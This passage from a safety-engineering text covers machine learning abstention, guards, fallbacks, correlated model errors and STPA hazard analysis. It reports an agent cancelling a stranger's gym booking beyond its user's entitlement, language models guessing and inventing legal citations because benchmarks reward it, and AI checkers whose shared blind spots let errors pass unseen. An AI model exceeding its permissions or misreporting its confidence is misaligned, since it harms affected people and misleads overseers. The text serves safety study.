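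Real networks behave similarly. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that a common type of neural network is almost always highly confident about inputs far from its training data. Such a network reduces to a single linear formula far enough out in any one direction, so its scores generally keep growing with distance. Hein and colleagues trained networks to be less confident far from the data, with little effect on accuracy elsewhere. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class whose score overtakes the others far from the data. Neither method would detect a patient who is unusual in a way the hospital does not measure.

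Varshney advises sending any rare combination of features to a person, whatever the model's confidence. This requires a separate measure of how unfamiliar a case is, and COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis system, has one. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes how the system labels unfamiliar cases "indeterminate" instead of scoring them. COMPOSER uses conformal prediction, which measures how well a new case conforms to earlier ones, so it can reject many data entry errors as well as unusual patients.

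COMPOSER's developers later added a different response for ambiguous patients. According to *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, when a score falls in a high-uncertainty range, a language model evaluates 19 possible diagnoses, including severe sepsis and conditions that resemble it. This makes sense because more information can settle an ambiguous case, whereas the model has little basis for judging an unfamiliar one.

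Rejecting unfamiliar cases does not make the remaining predictions reliable. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that the hospital set COMPOSER to detect 80 per cent of sepsis cases. Earlier work had found that about one alert in five was correct at that setting.

Declining is safe only if someone or something else takes over. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that a person cannot step in when a machine has only milliseconds to act, so the machine needs an automatic way to stop or switch to a fallback. In a hospital there is usually time, but the screen must show "indeterminate" differently from "low risk". Otherwise a nurse may take the lack of an alert as reassurance.

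### How often language models guess

Language models often guess when they could answer "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, attribute this to both training and testing. The initial training on large amounts of text produces errors about facts that the text does not repeat. An earlier version, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), gives the example that if 20 per cent of birthdays appear exactly once in the text, the model should be wrong about at least 20 per cent of birthdays after this stage.

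Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 per cent chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing. Human feedback can add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones.

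Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which covers fields such as health, law and software engineering, does count guesses. The company divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals, and calls the result the hallucination rate, though "guessing rate" describes it better. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50 per cent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and 4 per cent for its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59 per cent for the new GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Google's and OpenAI's newer models were more capable overall than the ones they followed, but had higher guessing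 rates.

These rates are shares of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 per cent of the questions correctly, so its guessing rate of 11 per cent means about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the leader on this test, answered 79 per cent correctly and had a net score, correct answers minus wrong ones, of 67. That implies about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions and a guessing rate of about 57 per cent. Per 100 questions, Fable gives 21 more correct answers than Carbon and about 7 more wrong ones. Fable is the better choice unless a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a correct one does good, as a wrong drug dose easily could.

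Questions about things that do not exist come closer to a region without data. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 language models to classify microbes with invented names and told them they could answer "NA". About a third of the responses were made up. The rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for GPT-5 nano to 92 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B, both small models. The full-sized GPT-5 did slightly worse than GPT-5 nano, so size alone does not explain the differences.

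Developers can train models to decline more often, but the obvious method is unreliable. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and c, a value between 0 and 1, for falling back on a safe option. A model that maximises this reward should attempt a task only when its chance of success is greater than c. In a maze with an easily reached safe square, standard training soon produced a model that always went to the safe square when c was 0.3 or higher, and one that almost never did when c was 0.1. Once a model nearly always does the same thing, standard training gives it hardly any signal to change.

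Arora and colleagues therefore maximised a different quantity, (1 − c) × log(probability of success) + c × log(1 − probability of error), which keeps that signal strong. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, errors fell from 79.1 to 8.9 per cent, while the success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points. Since the model originally got at most 20.9 per cent of problems right, it lost at least about a seventh of its correct answers. Most users would probably accept that loss to avoid so many wrong answers. The experiments used small language models and problems whose answers a computer can check, whereas a hospital may never learn whether a patient who recovered after antibiotics had sepsis.

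Kalai and colleagues want the best-known tests to stop penalising "I don't know", because developers train models to do well on them. Artificial Analysis (2026) has moved partly in this direction. Its main index now gives 5 per cent of its weight to not guessing, but 10 per cent to accuracy on the same questions.

### Procedural safeguards

Procedural safeguards are measures outside a system's core design, such as audits, staff training and posted warnings. Varshney adds software interfaces that warn people who are setting up a model incorrectly, as well as open code and data, which outsiders can inspect. Varshney and Alemzadeh also include simulations of rare events, such as a surgical robot receiving faulty sensor readings or a wrong command from a novice. To learn which events to prepare for, they analysed 14 years of incident reports held by the FDA.

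This strategy is the easiest to apply to large models because it does not require anyone to understand their parameters. Artificial Analysis, for example, can measure a model's guessing without inspecting them. Openness works less well for large models. Varshney warned that open code is not enough, because data also determine a model's behaviour, and that companies whose business depends on their data have little reason to share them. Publishing a model's weights is not enough either, since they do not show what data it was trained on.

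Procedures may also be formally in place but fail in practice. Varshney distinguishes nominal safety, which means meeting the regulations and design criteria, from substantive safety, which is how the system performs over the long term. A hospital could train every nurse to use the alert and still have too few nurses to answer it. Mohseni and colleagues' taxonomy covers only the algorithm and leaves out procedural safeguards, so a team that used it as a complete checklist would overlook this problem.

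### Consequential and low-stakes applications

These remedies cost money and sometimes reduce accuracy, so Varshney reserves them for high-stakes uses such as prison sentencing, which he calls Type A. Type B applications operate on a large scale with little at stake in each decision, such as how much to compress a video stream every few seconds. Varshney finds that serious consequences and high uncertainty go together, though he sees no reason in principle why they should. A video service has enormous amounts of data and can test changes on its customers, while a court lacks that much data and cannot run such tests. Varshney therefore considers empirical risk minimisation enough for Type B.

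The division works well for video compression but less well for advertising and recommendation, which Varshney and Alemzadeh also excluded in the 2017 version of their paper. They imagined someone who sees an advertisement for a lower-paying job instead of a better one and ends up with a worse life, but declined to treat such a "delayed and only hypothetical consequence" as a safety issue.

That exclusion depends on Varshney and Alemzadeh's decision to count only immediate harm to people, a condition that is not in the definition of safety they took from Möller and Hansson. A delayed harm is harder to trace but no less severe. They themselves expected the European Union's new data protection law to restrict recommendation systems and social networks as well as credit scoring.

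Their argument about data also has a gap. Billions of clicks remove most of the uncertainty about what people will click on, but they provide little evidence about whether a feed makes some users depressed or leads them to refuse a vaccine, unless the company also measures those outcomes. Even a tiny probability of harm can also affect many people when a feed has enough users. If a feed with a billion users seriously harmed one in a million of them, it would harm a thousand people.

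The research Narayanan and Kapoor cited on misleading posts and vaccine hesitancy suggests that the harm is real. However, it concerns the content people saw and does not separate the effect of the recommendation system from that of users who shared the posts. It gives good reason to investigate recommendation systems as a possible hazard, but does not measure how much harm they do.

Chatbots fit the division even less well, because they combine Type B's scale with some of Type A's consequences. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 American court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, lawyers who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations had to pay more than $110,000. The lawyers should have checked, but their loss was immediate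 and real. The data site Voronoi cites a European Broadcasting Union finding that AI assistants misrepresented the news in 45 per cent of the cases it evaluated. This figure measures errors, and how much harm they caused is unknown.

One person may ask the same chatbot for a film recommendation and then about chest pain, so it makes more sense to classify each use than the whole product. Arora and colleagues tested a method that could help, in which they trained a single model to follow instructions about how cautious to be. A developer could have such a model answer a question about a drug dose only when it is very likely to be right, but let it guess which film the user would enjoy.

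## Guards, fallbacks and limits around the component

Even a model trained to be cautious will sometimes recommend a wrong drug dose with full confidence. Engineers can design the rest of the system so that such mistakes do little damage. They restrict what the component can do and define the conditions in which it may operate. They also add guards, which are separate checks that run on each output during operation and can block or replace it. When a check fails, the system switches to a fallback, which is a safer state or a simpler method.

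### Permissions, operating limits and checks

The easiest protection to add is often least privilege, which means giving a component only the permissions its task requires. The sepsis alert has to read measurements and display a message, but it never has to order antibiotics, so the record system should reject any order from it. This limit works no matter how wrong the model is, because nobody has to judge individual outputs.

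Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, retell a case that ABC News reported in Australia. A man asked an agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The booking software did not check who was allowed to cancel a reservation, so the agent removed the person at the front of the queue. The man moved up to third and told the agent to undo the change, but it could not. An agent with permission to change only its user's booking could not have removed anyone else, however it interpreted the request.

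Operating limits are harder to enforce. The National Academies committee gives the example of a car that drives itself only on motorways, in daylight and good weather. Satellite positioning can confirm that the car is on a motorway, but recognising fog may require a camera and a second model, which will also make errors. The designers have to set that model to catch nearly every departure from the permitted conditions without raising too many false alarms. The hospital can enforce some limits exactly, such as using the alert only for adults, because the record system stores each patient's age. However, the hospital has no exact test for whether a patient is unlike those in the training data.

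Checks on outputs range from simple limits to comparison with a second method. In the hospital, the absence of an alert most needs checking, because a guard that examined only alerts would never find a patient the model had missed. The hospital could run a simple rule based on pulse, breathing and blood pressure on every patient, and display a warning when the rule and the model disagree.

A fallback can be less drastic than a complete stop. If a car's cameras cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies committee suggests that the car slow down and move closer, which may let the cameras recognise it. The guard and the fallback must also keep working when the component fails. Ancel (2024) describes flight tests of an uncrewed aircraft whose safety software ran independently of an autopilot that nobody had shown to be safe.

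### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the best-known form of this design, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. A complex controller that performs well but can't be fully verified runs the machine most of the time. A simple controller performs less well, but engineers have verified that it keeps the machine safe. A switch, also simple enough to verify, hands control to the simple controller when necessary. Safety then depends on the switch and the simple controller, so the complex one can be as opaque as a neural network.

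The switch must act before the system reaches its safety limit, while the simple controller can still recover. Suppose an aircraft must stay above 1,000 feet and is descending at 100 feet per second. If the simple controller loses 300 feet while pulling up, it has to take over by 1,300 feet. If the switch checks the altitude once a second, the aircraft could fall another 100 feet between checks, so the threshold should be 1,400 feet.

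Fighter aircraft already use a system of this kind to avoid hitting the ground. When it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that this system contains no machine learning and that the complex controller it supervises is the human pilot.

Switching suddenly from the pilot's commands to a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, can ruin a manoeuvre that was still safe. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that blends the two instead. The software needs a mathematical model of the aircraft, a safety limit and a backup manoeuvre. It continually calculates whether the backup manoeuvre could still bring the aircraft back without breaking the limit. The pilot's commands pass through unchanged when the aircraft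 is far from the limit, and the software gives the backup manoeuvre more weight as the aircraft gets closer, up to full control.

Singletary and colleagues tested this on a modified F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights. The pilot tried to exceed limits on altitude, acceleration and position, and the software prevented it every time. The commands came from a pilot rather than an AI, but the guard's calculation is the same for both. That calculation relies on a mathematical model of the aircraft, and 14 scenarios are too few to show how often the model is wrong.

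### A neural network with a table of its mistakes

Collision avoidance in airliners shows how conventional software can bound a learned component. ACAS X, a planned replacement for the current system, warns pilots of nearby aircraft and advises them how to manoeuvre. Its designers calculated the best advice for each combination of positions, headings and other conditions, and stored the results in a table that takes up hundreds of gigabytes. One part of the table still exceeds 2 gigabytes after engineers thinned it out about 180-fold, while a current flight computer may have only half a gigabyte of memory.

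A neural network can reproduce most of a table of collision-avoidance advice in far less space, but some of its answers will be wrong, and wrong advice could turn an aircraft towards the one it should avoid. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) train a network on the table and run it on every entry. Wherever the network's answer differs from the original, they save the correct answer in a second, much smaller table. In use, the software checks this second table first and runs the network only if the situation is not listed there.

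The best networks had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 nodes each and got at least 97 per cent of the entries right. The system, including its table of corrections, was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones. It agreed with the original table at every point. A less accurate network would have done the same with a longer list of corrections, so the network's accuracy affects how much memory the system needs and not how safe it is.

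This guarantee covers only the points in the table, but real aircraft also fly between them. Christensen and colleagues used simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X, and in the horizontal version both aircraft fly at a constant 200 feet per second. The tables for the complete system are up to ten thousand times larger. The new system will also reproduce any bad advice in the original table.

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian (2019) used verification tools to bound the network's outputs and then worked out every way an encounter could end. The proofs assumed limits on how the aircraft would move, and when Julian relaxed those limits, potentially unsafe encounters appeared.

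Christensen and colleagues could list every mistake because they had a precalculated right answer for every entry. Nobody has such a table for pedestrians or septic patients, so engineers have to monitor the component's behaviour instead. Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* describes a demonstration in which a neural network steered an aircraft on the ground and several different monitors kept it safe despite defects in the network. This is weaker evidence than a complete list of mistakes because it covers only the defects that the demonstration included.

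### Calculating what a guard is worth

Harm gets past a guard when the component fails and the guard misses the failure:

Rate of harm = component's failure rate × share of those failures that the guard misses

If the component fails once in 1,000 uses and the guard misses 1 per cent of those failures, harm follows once in 100,000 uses. If the guard tends to err on the same cases as the component and misses half of the failures, harm follows once in 2,000 uses, 50 times as often. The share of the component's failures that the guard misses is called the conditional miss rate. The guard's average error rate across all cases can be a very poor estimate of this rate.

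Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula that shows how little overlap it takes. If two checks are wrong at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

Rate at which both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

When failures are rare, a correlation between the component's errors and the guard's that looks small can remove most of the guard's value. If the component is wrong on one case in 1,000 and the guard on one in 100, with no correlation, the guard is wrong on 1 per cent of the component's failures. A correlation of 0.16 raises that to 50 per cent.

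The other drawback of this guard is false alarms. Suppose the component fails 100 times in 100,000 uses, and the guard raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the correct outputs. It will then raise 999 false alarms. That is about ten for each harm it prevents if it catches 99 of the failures, and about twenty if it catches only 50. The guard is worth having only if one harm is worse than that many unnecessary fallbacks. If the fallback is to brake a car hard on a busy motorway, an unnecessary one can itself cause a crash.

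*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measured how often a checker accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects correct ones. A small language model solved hard maths problems, and a second model accepted or rejected each solution without seeing the correct answer. The small model was wrong 39 per cent of the time. GPT-4o mini, a cheap checker, accepted 42 per cent of the wrong answers, so errors got through on about 16 per cent of all problems. GPT-4.1, a stronger checker, accepted about 5 per cent of the wrong answers, so errors got through on only about 2 per cent of all problems. But it rejected 46 of every 100 solutions, and roughly 9 of those 46 were correct.

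On easier problems, the share of wrong answers that the lightweight checker accepted rose from 12 to 55 per cent as the model it was checking grew from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Rajput and colleagues attribute this to more capable models making subtler mistakes. Overall harm may not increase, because more capable models usually make fewer mistakes, but the checker's miss rate for one model will not hold for that model's successor.

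One experiment showed that a team cannot judge a guard by the guard's own reports. Repeated retraining on corrected answers made a small model worse, but the error rate estimated by the checker guarding it stayed near 3 per cent while the true rate ranged from 14 to 32 per cent. A hospital that counted only the missed patients its guard had found would make the same mistake. It needs another source, such as a review of patients whose sepsis came to light later.

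### Whether different models make the same mistakes

In the 1970s, software engineers began to commission several versions of a program from separate teams, hoping the versions would fail at different times. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts an experiment in which the versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Many of the shared faults came from a few difficult geometric calculations. Later work found that using several versions could still be more reliable than using one, even though their failures were not independent.

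Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even when different companies had built them. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

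Using a different model as the guard gives less protection than it would if the two models failed independently. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, gave retail and financial tasks to pairs of agents working in sequence and scored each agent with ordinary code. When both agents ran on the same model, each failed on slightly under 40 per cent of the tasks. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on about 15 per cent of the tasks, but both failed on 36 per cent. When the first agent failed, the second also failed 92 per cent of the time, or 87 per cent when it ran on another company's model. The second agent worked from the first one's output, which may explain some of this, but agents that worked separately also tended to fail together.

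Gorbett and colleagues found a similarly small benefit from pairing models of different families to judge whether statements were true. They used simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, using different families lowered the correlation between the models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as whether the two were related.

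The most encouraging result comes from *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), which planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by an AI. Two reviews by the model that wrote them found 42.7 per cent of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by a strong model from another company raised this to 56.7 per cent. Two reviews by the strong model did not find significantly fewer, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. A cheaper model from a third company did no better than the original one.

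Adding more models soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts k correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

Effective number of judges = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × average correlation]

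For nine judges, this gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Kohli could not have raised this number above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6, by adding more judges. The panel's majority vote was right 72 per cent of the time, no better than its best member, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. How hard people found the questions explained only a small part of this gap. On the Colombian law questions, a vote among 15 models was right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for the best single model.

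Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models in a group fail on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 per cent, whereas the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 per cent. The exact rate is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems, but shared failures are not confined to small or old models.

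*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) explains why adding more checks eventually stops reducing the share of failures missed. Suppose a guard misses half of a component's failures in a single check. If each check independently has an even chance of catching each failure, three checks will miss only one in eight. But if the guard always catches the same half, three checks will still miss the other half.

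An engineer who uses one model to check another should test the guard on real failures of the component it will protect, because models from different companies may still fail on the same inputs. Where possible, the guard should also use information that the component lacks. In *HALLMARK* (2026), three language models detected only 66 to 73 per cent of AI-generated fake citations. A program that searches a court's own database would catch nearly every nonexistent case, but would raise some false alarms over misprinted references.

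### When a guard cannot help

Some systems have no safe state to fall back on. An aircraft in flight cannot stop as a train can, and a surgical robot may be halfway through a cut when its guard detects a fault. The sepsis alert has no safe output either. Without alerts, septic patients go untreated, and alerts for everyone would leave the nurses unable to tell who needed help. The fallback is then the nurses' own monitoring, if they still have time for it. Some actions also cannot be undone, as in the case of the man on the gym waiting list, so the guard has to check them before the system takes them.

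A guard needs a definition of a wrong output, which is hard to write for a general-purpose agent. Engineers can still block particular actions, such as a payment above a set amount or an email to someone outside the company. If 30 per cent of harmful failures break such a rule, a guard that enforces the rules perfectly still misses the other 70 per cent.

Checking a component's output can be as hard as producing it. To find out whether a camera-based model has missed a pedestrian, a guard has to detect pedestrians itself. Bloomfield and Rushby want AI-based checkers to be demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor, but an engineer who had such a checker might use it in place of the original component.

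The solution is to give the guard an easier task. The simple radar in Winther and Fredriksen's example cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a post, but it can often detect that something solid is within the car's stopping distance. The car will then brake for some harmless objects, and the radar will not help with a pedestrian who is still on the pavement but about to step out.

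## Finding hazards by mapping control across the system

Hazards have to be identified before engineers can guard against them. One long-established method lists how each part of a system might fail. A newer method looks for ways that decisions by the people, organisations and machines directing the system could cause harm, even if every part works.

### Failed parts and inadequate control

The older method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers have used on the space shuttle and in nuclear power plants. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) describe its steps in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*. Engineers list everything a part or process has to do and the ways each function could fail. They give each failure three scores from 1 to 10, for how severe its effect is, how often its cause is likely to occur, and how hard it is to detect. They multiply the scores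 to get a risk priority number and address the failures with the highest numbers first.

A hospital team might score a model's failure to flag a septic patient 9 for severity, 4 for frequency and 7 for difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to get 252. The scores are only rough ranks, so multiplying them can mislead. For example, a rare but fatal failure with scores of 10, 1 and 3 gets 30, which is lower than the 48 for a common nuisance with scores of 2, 6 and 4.

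FMEA is good at finding weak parts but less helpful when the problem is in how the parts interact. The team could list "nurse dismisses a correct alert" as a failure, but that would treat the nurse as the faulty part and leave the alert's threshold unexamined.

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed a different account of accidents, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). In STAMP, a system is safe as long as it stays within certain limits, and accidents happen when inadequate control lets it go outside them. A controller can be a person, an organisation or a program. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, lists what each controller needs: a goal that includes the safety limits, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a picture of how the process works and what state it is in. Leveson calls this picture a process model, though it need not be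 a trained model.

Accidents often happen because a controller is wrong about the state of the system it controls. The software on the Mars Polar Lander cut the engines because it had registered a landing that had not happened. Dobbe's example is a 2016 crash in Florida that killed the driver of a Tesla on Autopilot when the car did not brake for a truck crossing the road ahead. American investigators acknowledged that both drivers had made mistakes, but also found that Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a truck crossing its path, and that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Replacing a broken part would not have prevented this crash. Dobbe instead suggests a limit on the whole system, requiring either that the car detect crossing vehicles or that the feature be available only where its mistakes cannot put anyone in danger.

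### The four steps applied to the sepsis alert

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is Leveson's procedure for finding such problems before they cause accidents. Investigators use the same accident model afterwards, as they did for the Fukushima nuclear disaster.

The analysts first name the losses and hazards. For the hospital, the main hazard is still that a patient with sepsis goes untreated, which can lead to death or lasting injury. A second is that staff give sepsis treatment to a patient who does not have it. The analysts then reverse each hazard to get a constraint, such as "every patient with sepsis must receive treatment in time".

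Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a map of who or what directs each part of the system and what feedback they receive. For the hospital, it might look like this:

| Controller | What it controls | Control action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Vendor | Clears the product for stated uses | Test results, reports of harm |
| Vendor | Machine learning component | Trains and updates the model | Performance data from hospitals |
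| Managers | Component and nurses | Agree the threshold, assign staff | Monthly count of alerts and deaths |
| Component | Nurses' attention | Displays an alert | Measurements in the record system |
| Nurse | Doctor's attention | Calls the doctor | The patient's condition |
| Doctor | Treatment | Orders tests and drugs | Test results, the patient's response |

The last column already shows two gaps. The managers do not learn how long alerts wait for an answer, and the nurses do not learn which of the alerts they dismissed were correct.

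In the third step, the analysts ask how each control action could lead to a hazard. They consider four possibilities: the controller does not take the action, takes it when it should not, takes it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late.

| Control action | Missing | Wrongly given | Mistimed | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component displays an alert | No alert for a septic patient | Alert for a healthy patient draws the nurse away from a septic one | Alert comes after the patient has collapsed | Alert disappears before anyone reads it |
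| Nurse calls the doctor | Nurse dismisses a correct alert | Nurse calls the doctor away from a sicker patient | Nurse finishes other tasks first | Nurse gives up after one unanswered call |
| Managers assign nurses to alerts | No extra nurse when the alert is installed | Managers take nurses away from watching patients the model may miss | Extra nurses arrive months after the alerts begin | Extra nurses leave while the alerts continue |
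| Vendor updates the model | Vendor leaves a known fault in place | Update makes the model miss more patients | Update arrives before the hospital has rechecked its threshold | Not applicable |

Finally, the analysts trace the causes of each unsafe action and write a requirement to prevent it. For example, the component may fail to display an alert because a blood result reached the record system hours late and the model used an old one. The analysts then require the component to display "no score" when an essential measurement is older than a set limit.

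A nurse may dismiss a correct alert because most alerts are wrong. Only about one in five COMPOSER alerts is correct, so a nurse who dismisses every alert is right about four times out of five. The requirements are that the hospital tell nurses which dismissed alerts turned out to be correct, and that a second nurse review any dismissed alert if the patient's score keeps rising.

The managers' unsafe action is ending the funding for a second nurse. Suppose the component displays 60 alerts in a 12-hour shift and each takes 15 minutes to check. Checking them all takes 900 minutes, but one nurse has only 720. The managers pay for a second nurse during a three-month trial, see deaths fall, credit the model and end the funding. About 12 alerts per shift then go unanswered. To prevent this, managers must see waiting times every week and restore the second nurse before waits exceed an agreed limit.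 They could also reduce the work by raising the alert threshold, but the model would then miss more patients.

The vendor's update may improve the model's accuracy and still cause harm. If the new version gives slightly higher scores, the old threshold will produce more alerts than the nurses can answer. The hospital must test the threshold on its own past patients before anyone installs an update.

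An FMEA would probably find a fault like the late blood result. The other three problems can arise even when the model, the software and the staff all do what someone asked of them. Each requirement also traces back through an unsafe action and a hazard to a loss, so it can later be used as a claim in a safety case.

### Trials on machine learning systems

*Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) is the published analysis closest to this example. It applies STPA to the risk scores that many American doctors and pharmacists consult before prescribing or dispensing drugs such as opioids. At least 27 of the 50 states and the District of Columbia use scores based on machine learning. Five machine learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert worked from manuals and other public documents because they had no access to the system.

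States adopted the scores to reduce addiction and overdose deaths, but the developers had optimised them to reduce diversion, where drugs go to people or uses that the prescriber did not intend. Jatho and colleagues concluded that reducing diversion could instead lead to more deaths, for example if patients who were refused a prescription bought more dangerous drugs on the street. Testing how well the scores predict diversion would not reveal this problem, because an accurate score could still do harm.

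To explore whether companies would use such methods, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies between June and August 2022. The interviewer explained FMEA and STPA for about five minutes each, using a car tyre and a surgical technique as examples, and then discussed each for ten minutes.

The practitioners said both methods would bring structure to work that their companies did inconsistently. Many thought FMEA needed help from someone who understood the social setting, whereas STPA included people from the start. One ethicist warned that a diagram of controllers and feedback would represent social life poorly. A product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would need new kinds of staff and different incentives. These were first impressions from people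 without a background in safety engineering, most of them at large companies in North America. They suggest that practitioners would welcome more structure, but don't show that either method prevents harm.

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) tried the methods on a system that turns written descriptions into images. They held three 90-minute workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who had developed or evaluated such systems. They then carried out an FMEA and an STPA on each of three stages: preparing the training data, combining the image model with other models in a product, and using the product to make art.

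With both methods, the researchers found social and ethical problems as well as technical ones, although neither method was designed for this and the researchers knew little about the model's internals. Each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours. Rismani and colleagues describe the work as illustrative, not as a full analysis. Since one person led all six analyses, the results do not show whether someone else would have found the same hazards.

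In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) looked at the safety frameworks published by the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The frameworks mention workshops and discussions with experts, but he found no description of a systematic way to identify hazards. He applied STPA to a hypothetical company that uses an agent of unknown trustworthiness for its own research. He started with 18 hazards, followed one, and examined four unsafe actions in detail.

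Mylius found both technical and human causes. For instance, staff under pressure to finish their research might be slow to shut the agent down, even though the shutdown procedure worked. He concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured analysis "may" miss, and accepts that other systematic methods might find them too. That caution is appropriate, because he did not have a second team analyse the same case without STPA. He recommends that companies publish the method they use and try STPA on one threat first, recording what it costs and which new hazards it finds.

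### Learned controllers and welfare decisions

STPA requires analysts to list a controller's actions. This is difficult with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. The trained program is a single neural network that turns sensor readings directly into movements, with no separate command for an action such as avoiding a tree. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) divide the task into phases and treat each phase as a control action. They then vary the conditions in a simulator to find out when each action becomes unsafe.

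Their example is a delivery drone that flies through a forest. It got past a single tree every time in still air, 95 per cent of the time in a wind of 4.5 metres per second, and 55 per cent of the time at 9 metres per second. Even in still air, it sometimes came closer to the tree than the 25-centimetre limit. A success rate would not show this, because the drone entered a hazardous state without suffering a loss.

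Senczyszyn and colleagues judged the drone safe in winds up to 4.5 metres per second and around obstacles like those in training. That seems generous, because about one attempt in 20 failed at that wind speed. The still-air result came from only 20 flights, and a drone that crashed on one flight in ten would complete 20 in a row about 12 per cent of the time. They added more wind to the training but left the results for a later paper.

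In public services, outsiders often cannot see the control structure. Some Dutch cities publish registers of the algorithms they use. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied one city's entry for a program that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. The program applies written legal rules and is not a trained model, but the method would also work for one. Eight people from the city government, the municipal ombudsman's office and civil society groups took part. Six of them corrected a draft map of the system, and the researchers used the corrected maps for an STPA.

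The participants' contributions revealed hazards that the register did not. Caseworkers might accept a wrong recommendation because they believe software that applies the law cannot be biased. The city might handle complaints one at a time and never notice a pattern that would lead the developer to correct the program. A citizen might be unable to challenge a decision because nobody had published the error rate. The register stated that the city had assessed the program's effect on fundamental rights. De Troya and colleagues obtained that assessment, which described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

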